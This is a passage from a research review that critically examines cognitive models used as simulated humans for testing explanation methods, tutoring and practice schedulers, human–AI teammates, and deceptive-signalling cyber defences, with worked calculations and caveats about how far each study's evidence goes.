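where $\epsilon$ is the simulation's error for each explanation and $\mu$ is the human average. CoAX on Adult Income is an example. Its errors for the two visible charts differed by 4.2 points and the human averages by 5.7, so the order survived and the gap shrank.

The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three correlates positively with the human one half the time. Some models also got the order largely backwards. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in the teaching and reliance studies but scored −0.5 in a study where health professionals used explanations to improve a model. In a text-classification task, the language models did so well without explanations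 that there was little left to improve. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to user testing.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether explanations chosen by simulation serve people better. Lim, one of CoAX's creators, was a co-author. The team used small decision trees as simulated readers to predict which explanations would work best for each task, then tested the predictions with people. In the simulations, for instance, answering "what if" questions required an explanation that changes little between similar cases, while checking whether the AI uses a forbidden attribute required one that is faithful to every detail of its behaviour.

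The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven appeared among the 156 people who passed the comprehension checks, and none appeared in reverse. With about ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed real differences. Thirteen of the 17 appeared among the better-performing half of participants, but the researchers selected that half using the same scores they were comparing. They had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated readers answered them correctly only with the favoured explanation, which made differences easier to detect than they would be in ordinary use.

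## Simulated students for testing tutoring systems

Tutoring programs set problems, mark each step and offer hints. Their designers have to decide which problems to set, in what order, and when to show a worked solution. They usually settle these questions with A/B experiments, in which some students get one version of a lesson and the rest get another. MacLellan (2025) notes in *Model Human Learners* that design choices can be combined in trillions of ways, but each experiment compares only a few.

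A simulated student could try many versions of a tutoring system before real students use it. To be useful, the simulated student has to improve at a realistic rate and make realistic mistakes. Many tutoring programs already contain a statistical model of the student, such as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which uses a student's sequence of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that they have learned a skill. Such a model can't learn from the content of a problem, so it does little to help a designer predict the effects of rewriting problems.

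### How a simulated learner acquires a skill

SimStudent, a simulated learner from Carnegie Mellon University, stores its skills as production rules, as ACT-R does, but learns those rules itself from examples and feedback. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes its three learning mechanisms, called the how, where and when learners.

Suppose SimStudent faces the equation 2x = 8 and has no rule that applies. It requests a demonstration, and the tutor enters "divide 2". The how learner searches for a series of operations that would produce this entry. It finds that it can take the first whole number on the left, ignore its sign, and put it after the word "divide". The where learner identifies the cells on the screen that the rule should read, and after a second demonstration further down the page, it generalises the rule to any row. The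 when learner sets the conditions for using the rule, such as one side of the equation having a coefficient. On later problems, SimStudent tries the rule itself, and the when learner narrows or widens those conditions based on whether the tutor marks the step correct.

Because SimStudent generalises from a few examples, it can learn the wrong thing from a correct lesson. From an example where "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7, it may learn to subtract whatever number appears, and then subtract 2 from both sides of 4x − 2 = 5. Beginning algebra students often make the same mistake. But SimStudent made these humanlike errors only when the researchers gave it weak prior knowledge of algebra. With strong prior knowledge, it learned faster and almost never made them.

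SimStudent also learned separate rules for 3x = 12 and −x = 12, which human experts had treated as a single skill. Real students made far more errors on −x = 12, where the coefficient is not written. Koedinger and colleagues compared SimStudent's division of skills with the experts' in four subjects. SimStudent's division predicted students' answers better in three of them, but only slightly. In algebra, the typical prediction error fell from 0.4024 to 0.3999. In the fourth subject, fraction addition, SimStudent missed a distinction the experts had made, and the error rose from 0.3232 to 0.3343. The comparisons relied on a separate statistical model, fitted to students' answers, to determine which kind of equation was harder.

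Koedinger and colleagues compare testing a lesson on simulated students to a crash test. In one such test, SimStudent learned more when problem types were mixed than when they came in blocks, because mixing gave it more chances to correct rules that were too general. The best check would be to randomly assign real students to the same two lessons. As of 2015, nobody had run such an experiment for any of the simulated comparisons that Koedinger and colleagues describe.

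### Mixed or blocked fractions

MacLellan compared simulated students with the people in two experiments that other researchers had already run. He used Trestle, a model built in the Apprentice Learner Architecture, which combines mechanisms from SimStudent and several older simulated learners. Trestle can add, subtract, multiply and divide, but starts with no knowledge of fractions. If the tutor demonstrates a 6 in the box for a new denominator, Trestle may find that multiplying the two old denominators gives 6. It stores that procedure without the specific numbers, learns when to apply it, and raises or lowers the procedure's utility after feedback.

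The first experiment, by Patel, Liu and Koedinger, compared two orders of practice. One group of students practised adding fractions with the same denominator, then adding fractions with different denominators, then multiplying fractions. The other group did the same kinds of problems in random order. The random-order group made more errors during practice but did better on the test afterwards.

MacLellan created one simulated student for each of 78 real students and connected it to a machine-readable copy of the tutor. Each simulated student received the same problems in the same order as its human counterpart, but took its own actions and got its own feedback. Unlike model tracing, the simulation used no human answers. MacLellan did not tune any parameters to the human data.

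The simulated students reproduced both effects. Mixing multiplied the odds of a correct answer during practice by 0.50 for people and 0.40 for simulated students. On the test, it multiplied the odds by 2.35 for people and 7.75 for simulated students. The learning curves also had similar shapes. In the blocked condition, errors jumped for both groups whenever the type of problem changed, and both ended practice with similar error rates.

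The absolute scores were much less accurate. On the first problem, people had an average error rate of 53.8%, while the simulated students, which started with no knowledge of fractions, had an error rate of 100%. MacLellan's regression implies that on the final test a typical person had about a 59% chance of correctly adding fractions with different denominators after blocked practice and a 77% chance after mixed practice. A simulated student had about an 11% chance after blocked practice and a 48% chance after mixed practice. A designer relying on the simulation would have correctly chosen mixed practice but expected about twice the benefit that people got from it.

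One of MacLellan's explanations for the gap in the baseline test scores is that the simulated students lack prior knowledge. This is more convincing than his other suggestion, that more data might resolve the gap, because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Researchers can supply the missing knowledge by adjusting each simulated learner until its progress resembles a particular person's. *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) automates this adjustment. But the adjustment requires data from real students, which a designer may not have for a new lesson.

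### Why whole numbers helped

In the second experiment, by Lee, Betts and Anderson, 202 people tried to discover the rule for filling in a missing number in a diagram of boxes and arrows. They received no instruction, only feedback on whether each answer was correct. Only the correct procedure gave a whole number in the constrained condition, while wrong procedures could too in the unconstrained condition.

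MacLellan analysed only the hard problems, which the original researchers had designed so that prior knowledge would not help. On these, the simulated students matched both people's scores and the direction of the effect. People solved 19.1% of the constrained problems and 8.8% of the unconstrained ones, and the simulated students solved 19.6% and 10%. The paper's odds ratios, 0.17 for people and 0.46 for simulated students, make the agreement look worse. Much of the difference between them is because the regression for people adjusts for differences between individuals, while the one for simulated students does not.

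Lee and colleagues had suggested that constrained problems help because whole numbers are easier to calculate with than fractions. Both are equally easy for Trestle, yet it still did better on constrained problems. MacLellan therefore proposes that they help because they are less ambiguous. In one unconstrained problem the correct answer was 4, which a learner could reach by the correct route, 7 − 3, but also by 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. A learner who takes a wrong route gets the answer right but remembers a bad rule. The comparable constrained problem had only one route to its answer.

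This result gives designers a reason to check how many procedures lead to the correct answer, even if the arithmetic is already easy. It does not rule out the original explanation for people, who may benefit from both easier arithmetic and less ambiguity. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the number of possible procedures while keeping the arithmetic equally difficult.

MacLellan calls these results the first evidence that a computational model of learning can predict the main effects of several human A/B experiments. The model had no access to the answers, but MacLellan chose both experiments already knowing their results. The model had to predict the direction of three main effects across the two experiments, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. No designer has yet given real students a lesson chosen because Trestle did well on it.

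### Scheduling practice with a memory model

Models of memory have passed this last test in the narrower task of learning vocabulary. People remember a word longer if they space out their practice, but if they wait too long, they forget it and have to relearn it. A scheduler therefore has to work out when to review each word.

Pavlik and Anderson, in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, explained the benefit of spacing with a change to ACT-R's memory equations: memory traces no longer all fade at the same rate. Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues, in *Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models*, write the decay of the $k$th trace as

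$$d_k = c\,e^{m_{k-1}} + \alpha$$

where $m_{k-1}$ is the word's activation just before that practice, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Practising a word that is still fresh leaves a trace that fades quickly.

Suppose both constants are 0.2 and someone studies a word twice. If the second study comes one second after the first, its trace has a decay of 0.4. If it comes 100 seconds later, activation has fallen, so the decay is only 0.28. At 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) after the second study, its trace is three times as strong with the 100-second gap as with the one-second gap.

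The scheduler also has to consider time. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, express the learning per unit of time as

$$L = \frac{P S_b + (1-P) F_b}{P S_c + (1-P) F_c}$$

where $P$ is the probability of success, $S_b$ and $F_b$ are the benefits of success and failure, and $S_c$ and $F_c$ are their costs. Suppose a correct answer takes 3 seconds and a wrong one takes 11, including the time to read the correction. A difficult word with a 40% chance of success takes 7.8 seconds on average, and an easy one with a 90% chance takes 3.8. Even if the difficult word yields 50% more learning per attempt, the easy one yields more per second (0.26 units against 0.19).

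Pavlik and Anderson (2008), in *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice*, tested a scheduler that times practice of each word for when the expected long-term gain per unit of time is greatest. The best interval between practices grows as a word becomes more stable in memory. This schedule produced significantly better and faster recall than the other schedules in the experiment, with large effects.

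Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, used simulated students to choose a practice schedule, then tested it on people. Their memory model was a regression that tracks successes, failures and spacing, rather than ACT-R itself. They fitted it to data from 132 people learning Japanese–English word pairs, then simulated 28 ways of scheduling 22 minutes of practice. Each simulation had 200 students, who took a test three days later.

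In most of the schedules, the program always chose the word whose predicted chance of recall was closest to a threshold but below it. Other researchers had recommended a threshold of 40% based on an earlier simulation, but that simulation left out the time that failures take. Eglington and Pavlik's simulation included this time and found that the best threshold was 94%. It also predicted that a threshold of 98% would do worse, because learners would spend too long on a few words they already knew.

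People who practised with a threshold of 94% recalled about 47% of the words three days later, and those with a threshold of 86% about 48%. Both groups did significantly better than people with thresholds of 40% or 98% and people who saw each word about every 15 trials, a conventional spacing. The gain over the conventional schedule was about 40%. The simulation had underestimated recall, predicting about 40% of words at the 94% threshold, and its error was larger for harder schedules. But the range of schedules it identified helped real people learn more in the same time.

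The best threshold depends on the material. In further simulations, high thresholds lost much of their advantage when failures took less time or students learned more from them. A July 2025 note on the research page *optimizing practice scheduling* revises the advice for easy practice aimed at fluency, recommending that schedulers track changes in response time instead.

*Using optimally selected drill practice to train basic facts* (2008) describes two tests of a model-based scheduler for foreign-language vocabulary. In the first, students could choose between the scheduler and a program that cycled through the words, and they spent more time on the scheduler. In the second, students who had used it to learn the parts of Chinese characters were better at learning whole characters that contained them. In *Improving STEM K-12 Learning Using Optimal Spaced Retrieval*, Carvalho, Cao and colleagues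 studied spacing on a larger scale, with 1,050 students in 52 middle and high school classrooms. Spacing mainly helped students remember material they had practised in exactly the same form, and did little for transfer to new problems. Schools can use a memory model to schedule repeated questions, but they still have to decide whether remembering those questions is the goal.

### Two good models with opposite advice

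Lindsey and colleagues compared Pavlik and Anderson's model with one in which recall depends on how closely a person's mental context at the test resembles the context during study. Both models had fitted the results of spacing experiments well, but most of those experiments used only two study sessions.

The researchers used each model to find the best spacing for three sessions, running more than 200,000 simulations per model with different settings and delays before the test. In the ACT-R model, a long gap followed by a shorter one almost always worked best. In the context model, the best schedule usually had equal gaps or a short gap followed by a longer one, and the few relevant experiments seemed to support that model. A school that had tested only the ACT-R model would have had no warning that the best schedule depended on a disputed theory of forgetting.

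### The fractions policy that failed

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill developed an adaptive teaching policy for a fractions tutor, which chose each activity based on the student's work so far. Using a single student model, they predicted that the policy would do better than the existing lesson, but they found no significant difference when they tested both with real students.

Part of the problem is that searching for the best policy also selects for errors in the simulation. Suppose a researcher simulates 20 equally good policies, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy that looks best will, on average, appear about 9 points better than it is. If the researcher then evaluates that policy with the same simulator, the result will contain the same error.

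Doroudi and his colleagues responded with the *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), a method that tests each policy on several student models, including models that weren't used to create that policy. The results form a table, illustrated below with invented scores.

| Simulated student | Existing lesson | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to create policy A | 60 | 75 | 66 |
| Second model | 62 | 63 | 67 |
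| Third model | 65 | 58 | 69 |

Policy B is the better candidate for an experiment because it improves on the existing lesson in every row. A researcher who looked only at the first row would choose policy A, which has a larger predicted gain of 15 points, but that gain depends on one model's assumptions, and under another model policy A does harm. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* applies the method to the fractions tutor and to an earlier concept-learning experiment to show that it could identify both a policy likely to disappoint and one likely to help.

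The researchers used the matrix to choose a simple policy for the fractions tutor that several models predicted would beat the baseline, but a second experiment again found no significant difference. They later identified two differences that their simulations had not adequately accounted for. The new students were quite unlike those whose data had shaped the models, and the problems came in a different order than in earlier experiments. Testing a policy on several models cannot expose a mistake that all of them share.

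### Why vocabulary was easier than fractions

The vocabulary schedulers dealt with a simpler task because learning one Japanese word has little effect on learning the next, so the model can treat each word's history separately. What students learn from a fractions problem depends on their other skills, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. Children also learn fractions in class, where the tutor doesn't record their work. Trestle's scores were likewise accurate on puzzles where prior knowledge didn't help, but poor on fractions.

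Eglington and Pavlik also collected data to fit their model, using the same kind of word pairs, varied spacing and a three-day delay for some participants. The simulated students therefore faced conditions close to those of the final experiment.

Once practice began, the scheduler also received each person's real answers. If someone forgot a word the model predicted they would know, the model lowered its estimate and brought the word back sooner. Some programs adjust the model itself. *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented* (Liefooghe and van Maanen, 2023) describes RuggedLearning, a program that uses ACT-R's memory theory to find the fact a learner is about to forget. It compares the learner's response time with the predicted one and updates its parameters to reduce the difference. This kind of feedback can correct a wrong estimate of how quickly someone forgets,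 but it helps less when the model is wrong about how one skill affects another.

Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* counts 27 experiments that compared an adaptive policy learned from student data with another way of ordering lessons. Fourteen found a significant advantage for the adaptive policy, and nine found no significant difference. In two others the policy helped only weaker students, and in the last two it beat only some of the alternatives. Nine of the 14 successes involved word pairs or simple concepts, for which psychologists have reasonably good models. Seven of the 14 compared the policy only with random ordering or with other policies of the same kind, so they do not show that it would beat a good teacher's plan. At least 16 other papers built policies using only simulated data.

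A company with enough students can avoid much of this uncertainty. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large online tutor to estimate the effect of each of 43,000 hints and other forms of help, based on what real students did after answering a question incorrectly and receiving that help. A new hint has no such records, so its designer still needs either an experiment or a theory of how students learn.

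## Simulated teammates for human–AI teams

Many AI systems share a task with people, and each side has to anticipate the other. Researchers use cognitive models in place of the people in these teams, so that developers can train or test an AI teammate before anyone has to work with it. They also use cognitive models as the AI teammates, working with real people.

A simulated person should forget messages about as often as people do, but forgetting messages makes an artificial pilot worse at its job. If a crew does well with an artificial pilot, the pilot is useful, but it may still behave nothing like a human pilot.

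DDMLab's *Research Programs*, a description of work in Gonzalez's laboratory, includes a project of the first kind. The researchers use cognitive models in training and testing AI agents that learn by trial and error, then test those agents with other simulated people and with real people. In the most fully described case, though, a real person still plays the game, while the model follows the player and passes its estimates to an AI adviser.

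### Which victims to treat first

Lebiere and colleagues modelled players in a search-and-rescue game built in Minecraft. Three players with different roles have 15 minutes to find and rescue victims in a large building. Critical victims are worth more points, but they take longer to rescue and expire halfway through the game.

A player can treat each victim when they find them, or treat the critical ones first and come back for the others. The first strategy saves walking but may leave some critical victims too late. The second requires retracing steps, and time may run out before the player reaches the rest. Since neither strategy is clearly better, the researchers expected players to choose from experience, and built an instance-based learning (IBL) model of the choice.

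Each instance in the model's memory records how many critical and non-critical victims were in the room, which strategy the player used, how many points it earned and how long it took. For each strategy, the model blends the remembered points and times separately, then divides points by time, and it picks the strategy with the higher rate. If the blended values are 40 points in 60 seconds for treating critical victims first and 50 points in 100 seconds for treating everyone, the rates are 0.67 and 0.5 points per second. The model therefore predicts that the player will start with the critical victims, even though that earns fewer points in this room.

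The model starts with one invented memory of each strategy. In the standard version, the memory of putting critical victims first has twice the other's rate. Model tracing then keeps the model's memories matched to the player's. The model gets no feedback on what the other strategy would have earned, so one good early result can keep it on the same strategy for a long time. If the theory is right, the same happens to players.

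### How well it predicted players

The model's predictions were about 85% correct at first. Accuracy didn't rise noticeably until the model had shared 10 to 12 decisions with a player, and it reached 100% after 20 to 25 decisions.

The model's starting accuracy overstates how well it could predict players at that point. In a room with only critical victims, both strategies lead to the same behaviour, so any prediction counted as correct. The invented memories also favoured critical victims, as real players did from the start. Lebiere and colleagues removed both advantages by leaving out the ambiguous rooms and giving the two strategies equal starting values. Accuracy then began at chance and still rose to the same final level, which is good evidence that the model was learning about the players.

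They also compared the model with two simple rules. Predicting that a player would repeat the previous choice did much worse and never improved. Predicting the player's most common choice so far came close to the model, though it gained less from experience. Much of what the model learned was probably each player's favourite strategy. But the model made most of its mistakes when the two strategies had similar expected rates, and this pattern was much weaker for the most-common-choice rule. This suggests that players weighed the two strategies roughly as the model assumes.

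The model made each prediction before it was given the player's choice, and the researchers left its decay and mismatch penalty at their default values. Apart from the starting preference, then, the model was not fitted to the players' choices. However, the researchers evaluated only the traced version, which needs a real player to follow. The model also makes only one kind of decision, while a simulated crew member would have to explore the building and talk to its teammates as well.

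### Estimating what a player is about to forget

A player who leaves some victims for later has to remember where they are. To estimate how hard this is, Lebiere and colleagues used ACT-R's memory equations alone, without a model that plays the game. A victim enters memory when a player first finds them. Triaging the victim, moving them or placing a marker beside them counts as a rehearsal and raises the memory's activation. Evacuating the victim removes them from the calculation. The probability of forgetting victim $i$ is

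$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\rho-A_i)/\tau}}$$

where $A_i$ is activation, $\rho$ is the threshold below which recall usually fails, and $\tau$ reflects the noise in activation. Cognitive load is the sum of the odds of forgetting each victim:

$$\text{Load} = \sum_i e^{(\rho - A_i)/\tau}$$

A victim at the threshold adds 1. If $\tau$ is 1, a well-remembered victim one unit above the threshold adds 0.37, and a victim two units below it adds 7.4, or 20 times as much.

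With the usual decay of 0.5, a victim the player has seen only once adds an amount proportional to the square root of the time since that sighting, so a victim seen four minutes ago adds twice as much as one seen a minute ago. If the player went back a minute ago and placed a marker beside the older victim, that victim's contribution falls by two thirds.

"Load" is a slightly odd name for this quantity, which is easier to interpret as a risk of leaving something undone. A victim whom the player has completely forgotten takes no mental effort but adds more to the total every minute.

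Teams with higher load left more of their discovered victims without full treatment. This correlation was strong, and equally so in a team's first and second runs. Load also correlated with the final score, but about half as strongly in the second run as in the first, perhaps because skill and teamwork had begun to matter more.

Part of the correlation with errors comes from how the measure works. Only evacuation removes a victim from the sum, so a team that leaves many victims behind accumulates load whether its players forgot them or ran out of time. Each treatment step also counts as a rehearsal, which helps explain why victims whom nobody finished treating had a higher average probability of being forgotten. A stricter test would use the load at one moment to predict which victims a player will later fail to return to, and check the predictions by asking players where the remaining victims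 are.

### Whether the reminders helped

AI advisers from several research groups used the load estimate to decide when to step in. An adviser might remind a player about an untreated victim or suggest how to schedule a job that needed two people. In runs with an adviser, the correlation between load and errors largely disappeared, although teams still made some errors. Lebiere and colleagues take this as a sign that the advisers prevented the errors that load would have caused.

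That is possible, but the correlation would also disappear if teams with low load started making more errors, or if the teams in these runs differed less from one another. The paper does not compare error counts or scores between similar teams with and without an adviser. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the cognitive model, because any adviser that reminds people about unfinished jobs might help. A more useful experiment would randomly assign some teams to receive reminders timed by the load estimate and others to receive the same number of reminders at fixed intervals.

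### What 95% agreement means

Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, an article published by Carnegie Mellon, quotes Gonzalez as saying more generally that such a model may at first predict a person's choices little better than chance. After a few dozen decisions, her laboratory's models have matched up to 95% of a person's choices in some controlled tasks.

The article names no study. The Minecraft model improved in much the same way once its head start was gone, but it came from a different group. Gonzalez's laboratory has traced people's repeated choices between two options, which may be the kind of task she had in mind. In one such task, Gonzalez and Ferreira (2024) report in *Helping Humans Adapt to Changing Choice Environments* that their IBL model predicted people's choices better when rewards were increasing than when they were decreasing.

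The "up to 95%" figure is the best result, and even that accuracy can be easy to reach. If someone picks the same option 19 times out of 20, a program that always predicts that option is right 95% of the time without any theory of memory. The figure would be more informative if reported with the score of a simple rule, as in the Minecraft study.

It also provides little evidence about unstructured work. Someone writing a report with an assistant can accept a paragraph, rewrite half of it, ask for another or give up and phone a colleague. A modeller would have to decide which of these moments count as the same decision and, because the work has no score, what the person gained from each. Infrequent decisions are also a problem. A player makes a few dozen similar choices in an hour, whereas a manager might take two years to make as many hiring decisions, and by then both the manager and the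 assistant will have changed.

An accurate prediction helps the person only if the AI system can use it. DDMLab (2025), the laboratory's annual review, describes two studies in which a program used an IBL model to intervene in people's choices. The intervention worked best with a decay rate fitted to the individual in the increasing conditions, but the default rate worked better in the decreasing conditions.

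The same review describes work on an AI partner that has to coordinate with a person without communicating. In simulations and experiments, success depended on a well-tuned IBL model of the person and on the partner reasoning at a complementary depth. For example, if two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step aside because each expects the other to walk straight on, they still block each other. One of them has to expect the other to step aside, and keep walking. This is the most direct support here for the idea that a better model of the person makes a better AI partner, though the review gives no figures for the benefit.

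### An artificial pilot in a drone crew

Researchers who used a cognitive model as a teammate started with drone crews. In the simulator that Cooke describes, a navigator plans the route between targets, a pilot controls the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, and a payload operator sets the camera and takes the photographs. No crew member can finish a target alone. According to *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (2016), the payload operator and the pilot must negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera settings, and the crew then needs to be told whether the photograph was good.

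In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), an ACT-R program served as the pilot in ten crews. Another ten crews had an inexperienced human pilot, and in ten more an experimenter played an experienced pilot. The crews with the ACT-R pilot did as well over whole missions as the crews with an inexperienced pilot, but they processed targets less efficiently. The crews with an experienced pilot did better than both other groups on the study's other measures.

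With ten crews of each type, the study could have missed a moderate difference in mission scores, so it is generous to call their performance equal. The result is still impressive for a program that had to fly the aircraft and exchange text messages with two people.

The artificial pilot's weakness was communication. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* explains that members of good crews send more information without being asked than they request, because they anticipate what the others will need. Crews with the artificial pilot volunteered less. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* summarises research in which these crews communicated more rigidly than all-human crews and did worse when they met unexpected obstacles. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote crews, likewise attributes lower scores on coordinated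 awareness of a situation to artificial teammates' lack of anticipation.

These faults would matter even more if someone used the program in place of a human pilot. If a developer tested AI navigators with it, the best performer would be one that kept asking for information, because the artificial pilot seldom offered any. A human pilot who already sends the information might find the constant questions a nuisance. The developer would not see the problem in the mission score, which was about the same with the artificial pilot as with a novice.

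Gonzalez's laboratory has since used cognitive teammates in computer security. Yinuo Du and colleagues published *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* in 2025. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) group it with interactive defence games used to measure people working with cognitive agents.

Aref and colleagues' own experiment shows that an overall score can reveal little about such games. Eighty people each spent 40 rounds choosing which of six points in a simulated cloud system to protect from an AI attacker, and two reinforcement learning programs did the same task. The attacker could compromise at most one point per round, so if all six had held equal amounts of data, a defender who guessed wrong every time would still have protected 83% of it.

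People did slightly better than the programs in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten, and better again in the last twenty. The ranges overlapped throughout, but a program could match people's overall average and still differ from them at every stage. Unlike the programs, people were also more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. An IBL defender would probably show the same pattern, because a success raises the remembered value of the choice that led to it.

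### When cooperation depends on who the partner seems to be

People also respond to what they believe about a teammate. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some drone crews that their pilot was artificial and others that the pilot was a person in another location. The two groups behaved differently. A simulated human that reacts only to its partner's actions would miss any effect of such beliefs.

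*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (Dulam and Dancy, 2025) studied such beliefs in a game called Pig Chase. A player earns 25 points for trapping a pig with an AI partner, or 5 for leaving through an exit. The player loses a point with every move, and a round ends after 25 moves.

The researchers recruited 1,008 people in the United States and analysed 935. They told most of them that the AI had learned by watching Black people or by watching White people, sometimes with a photograph, and told a control group nothing about race. Every participant had the same partner, a standard path-finding program that had not learned by watching anyone.

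Scores differed between participants' racial groups. The AI's supposed background had no significant effect by itself, but its effect depended on the participant's group. Black participants tended to rate the AI as intelligent even when they scored poorly with it.

A small change in a player's belief about their partner can change the best choice in this game. Suppose that trapping the pig takes 10 moves, for a net gain of 15, that a failed chase uses all 25 moves, for a net loss of 25, and that the exit is three moves away, for a net gain of 2. The chase is worth more than the exit only if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 67.5%, so lowering the estimate from 70% to 65% changes the best choice from chasing the pig to leaving.

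Dulam and Dancy's ACT-R model has no such belief about its partner. It watches whether the AI is approaching the pig, and gives up if the AI keeps moving away. Otherwise it chooses its next move from the positions on the board. Its rules receive the same rewards and penalties as the players. The model also reproduces a mistake in which players stand next to the pig and turn on the spot while waiting for the AI, not realising that the AI moves only after they do. The researchers adjusted the activation setting for the memory behind this mistake by hand, trying −0.3 and −0.2 before settling on −0.15, which brought the model's scores closer to people's. Only 79 of the 935 participants had made this mistake.

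They then compared the model with each group using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. For participants in the combined Asian, mixed and other group, $R^2$ was 0.96 when the AI had a stated racial background and 0.83 when it had none. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 for White participants and was below 0.5 for Black participants.

Dulam and Dancy describe the highest of these values as accurate prediction, but the values measure fit, since the researchers had tuned the model to scores from the same experiment. The model also doesn't explain why perceived race mattered. It plays the same way regardless of what anyone has said about the AI, so the differences in $R^2$ show only which groups had scores similar to the model's. A company that tested an AI teammate on this model would be designing for only some of its users and could easily overlook how badly the model represented Black participants.

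The researchers suggest changing the model's memory settings and learning rate for each group, or using instance-based learning (IBL) to study individuals. An IBL model could simulate a trusting player by starting with memories of successful chases, or a suspicious player by starting with memories of failed ones. Both simulated players would revise their expectations as they played.

Researchers could avoid choosing the starting memories to suit the results by asking people before the game how often they expect the AI to cooperate, then building the memories from their answers. They could then predict how many people will head for the exit in the first few rounds, when players have had little time to correct a wrong belief through experience.

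## Simulated attackers in a security game

The simulated humans in this case represent attackers trying to steal from a computer system, rather than users, and the program tested on them is a defender that does well when they do badly. The method is still relevant to assistants because it follows the steps a developer would take to improve one. After an algorithm failed with real people, researchers used a cognitive model to find a possible explanation and design a new algorithm, which was then tested with new people. Assistants also present a similar design problem. An assistant that warns its user about a suspicious email or an unreliable answer will sometimes be wrong, and a user who ignores one warning without coming to harm may ignore the next.

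### Warnings that are sometimes bluffs

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes an abstract laboratory task called the Insider Attack Game. The player acts as an employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers. Two analysts, controlled by an algorithm, can each monitor one computer at a time. The screen shows each computer's reward, its penalty and how often an analyst monitors it. After the player picks a computer, a message may warn that it is being monitored. The player then either continues and receives the reward or the penalty, or withdraws and receives zero points. The game has four rounds of 25 turns.

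Because two analysts can't cover six computers, the algorithm bluffs. It uses a scheme from game theory that always sends a warning when the chosen computer is monitored. When it isn't, the scheme sends a false warning with probability

$$q = \frac{m\,L}{(1-m)\,R}$$

where $m$ is the probability of monitoring, $L$ the penalty and $R$ the reward. One computer in the game has a reward and a penalty of 5 and is monitored 36% of the time, so $q$ is 0.36/0.64, or about 56%. Half of its warnings are then true, and a player who continues after a warning can expect to gain nothing on average. The theory assumes that a perfectly rational player will withdraw in that case. Since warnings appear on two thirds of turns, such a player would attack on only 33%.

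The 98 people who played against this scheme attacked on 79.4% of turns and continued after nearly three quarters of the warnings. Another 96 people also saw how often the warnings for each computer were bluffs, and they attacked about as often (81.1%). Without any warnings, people attacked 98.4% of the time. The bluffs therefore reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicted.

The scheme sets the expected value of attacking after a warning at zero (in practice, slightly below), so players lost almost nothing by ignoring the warnings, and calling them irrational would be a little harsh. Total points did not differ between the conditions with and without warnings. The theory's prediction depended on players heeding a warning when the two options were nearly equal in value, and most attacked instead.

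### What the simulated attacker remembers

Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues built an instance-based learning (IBL) model of the attacker in ACT-R before they had any human data, and described it in *Learning about Cyber Deception through Simulations* (2018). Once the model had experience with the bluffing scheme, it attacked on just under half of turns. This was closer to people's behaviour than the prediction for a rational attacker, but still about 30 percentage points too low.

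The researchers then revised the model so that each memory of a turn records the computer's reward, penalty and monitoring rate, whether a warning appeared, what the attacker did and how many points resulted. The simulated attacker picks the computer with the highest blended value. It then decides whether to continue by recalling only what happened on earlier turns with or without a warning, because the warning message covers the computer's details on the screen.

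The most important change was to have the simulated attacker also store the outcome it expected. Suppose its only memory of warnings is an expectation of 5 points, formed from the instructions, and it attacks and loses 6. If all memories count equally, a model that stores only outcomes now values an attack at (5 − 6)/2 = −0.5 and withdraws next time. A model that also stores its expectation before the attack has two memories of 5 and one of −6, which average 1.3, so it attacks again. The researchers describe this persistence of optimism after a loss as a form of confirmation bias. The same mechanism can keep a pessimistic attacker from ever attacking.

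With this change, the model attacked about as often as people did, with a typical error of 4 percentage points from turn to turn. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports that a version that doesn't store expectations attacks only about 49% of the time. The changed model also reproduced the differences between individuals, from cautious players to those who nearly always attacked.

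The researchers left decay and noise at their usual values, but they changed what the model stores and compares after seeing how people played. The model's agreement with those players is therefore a fit, although the researchers describe the results as accurate predictions. They also compared the model with a group that knew the bluffing rates. Given the same information, the model attacked less often than the group did, with a typical error of 13 points. The version without the information matched the group much better, which suggests that these players made little use of it.

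With model tracing, the model matched 86–91% of individual choices, depending on the round. Always predicting "attack" would have been right about 79% of the time, so the model was only about 7–12 percentage points more accurate than that baseline.

### A scheme to rebuild trust in warnings

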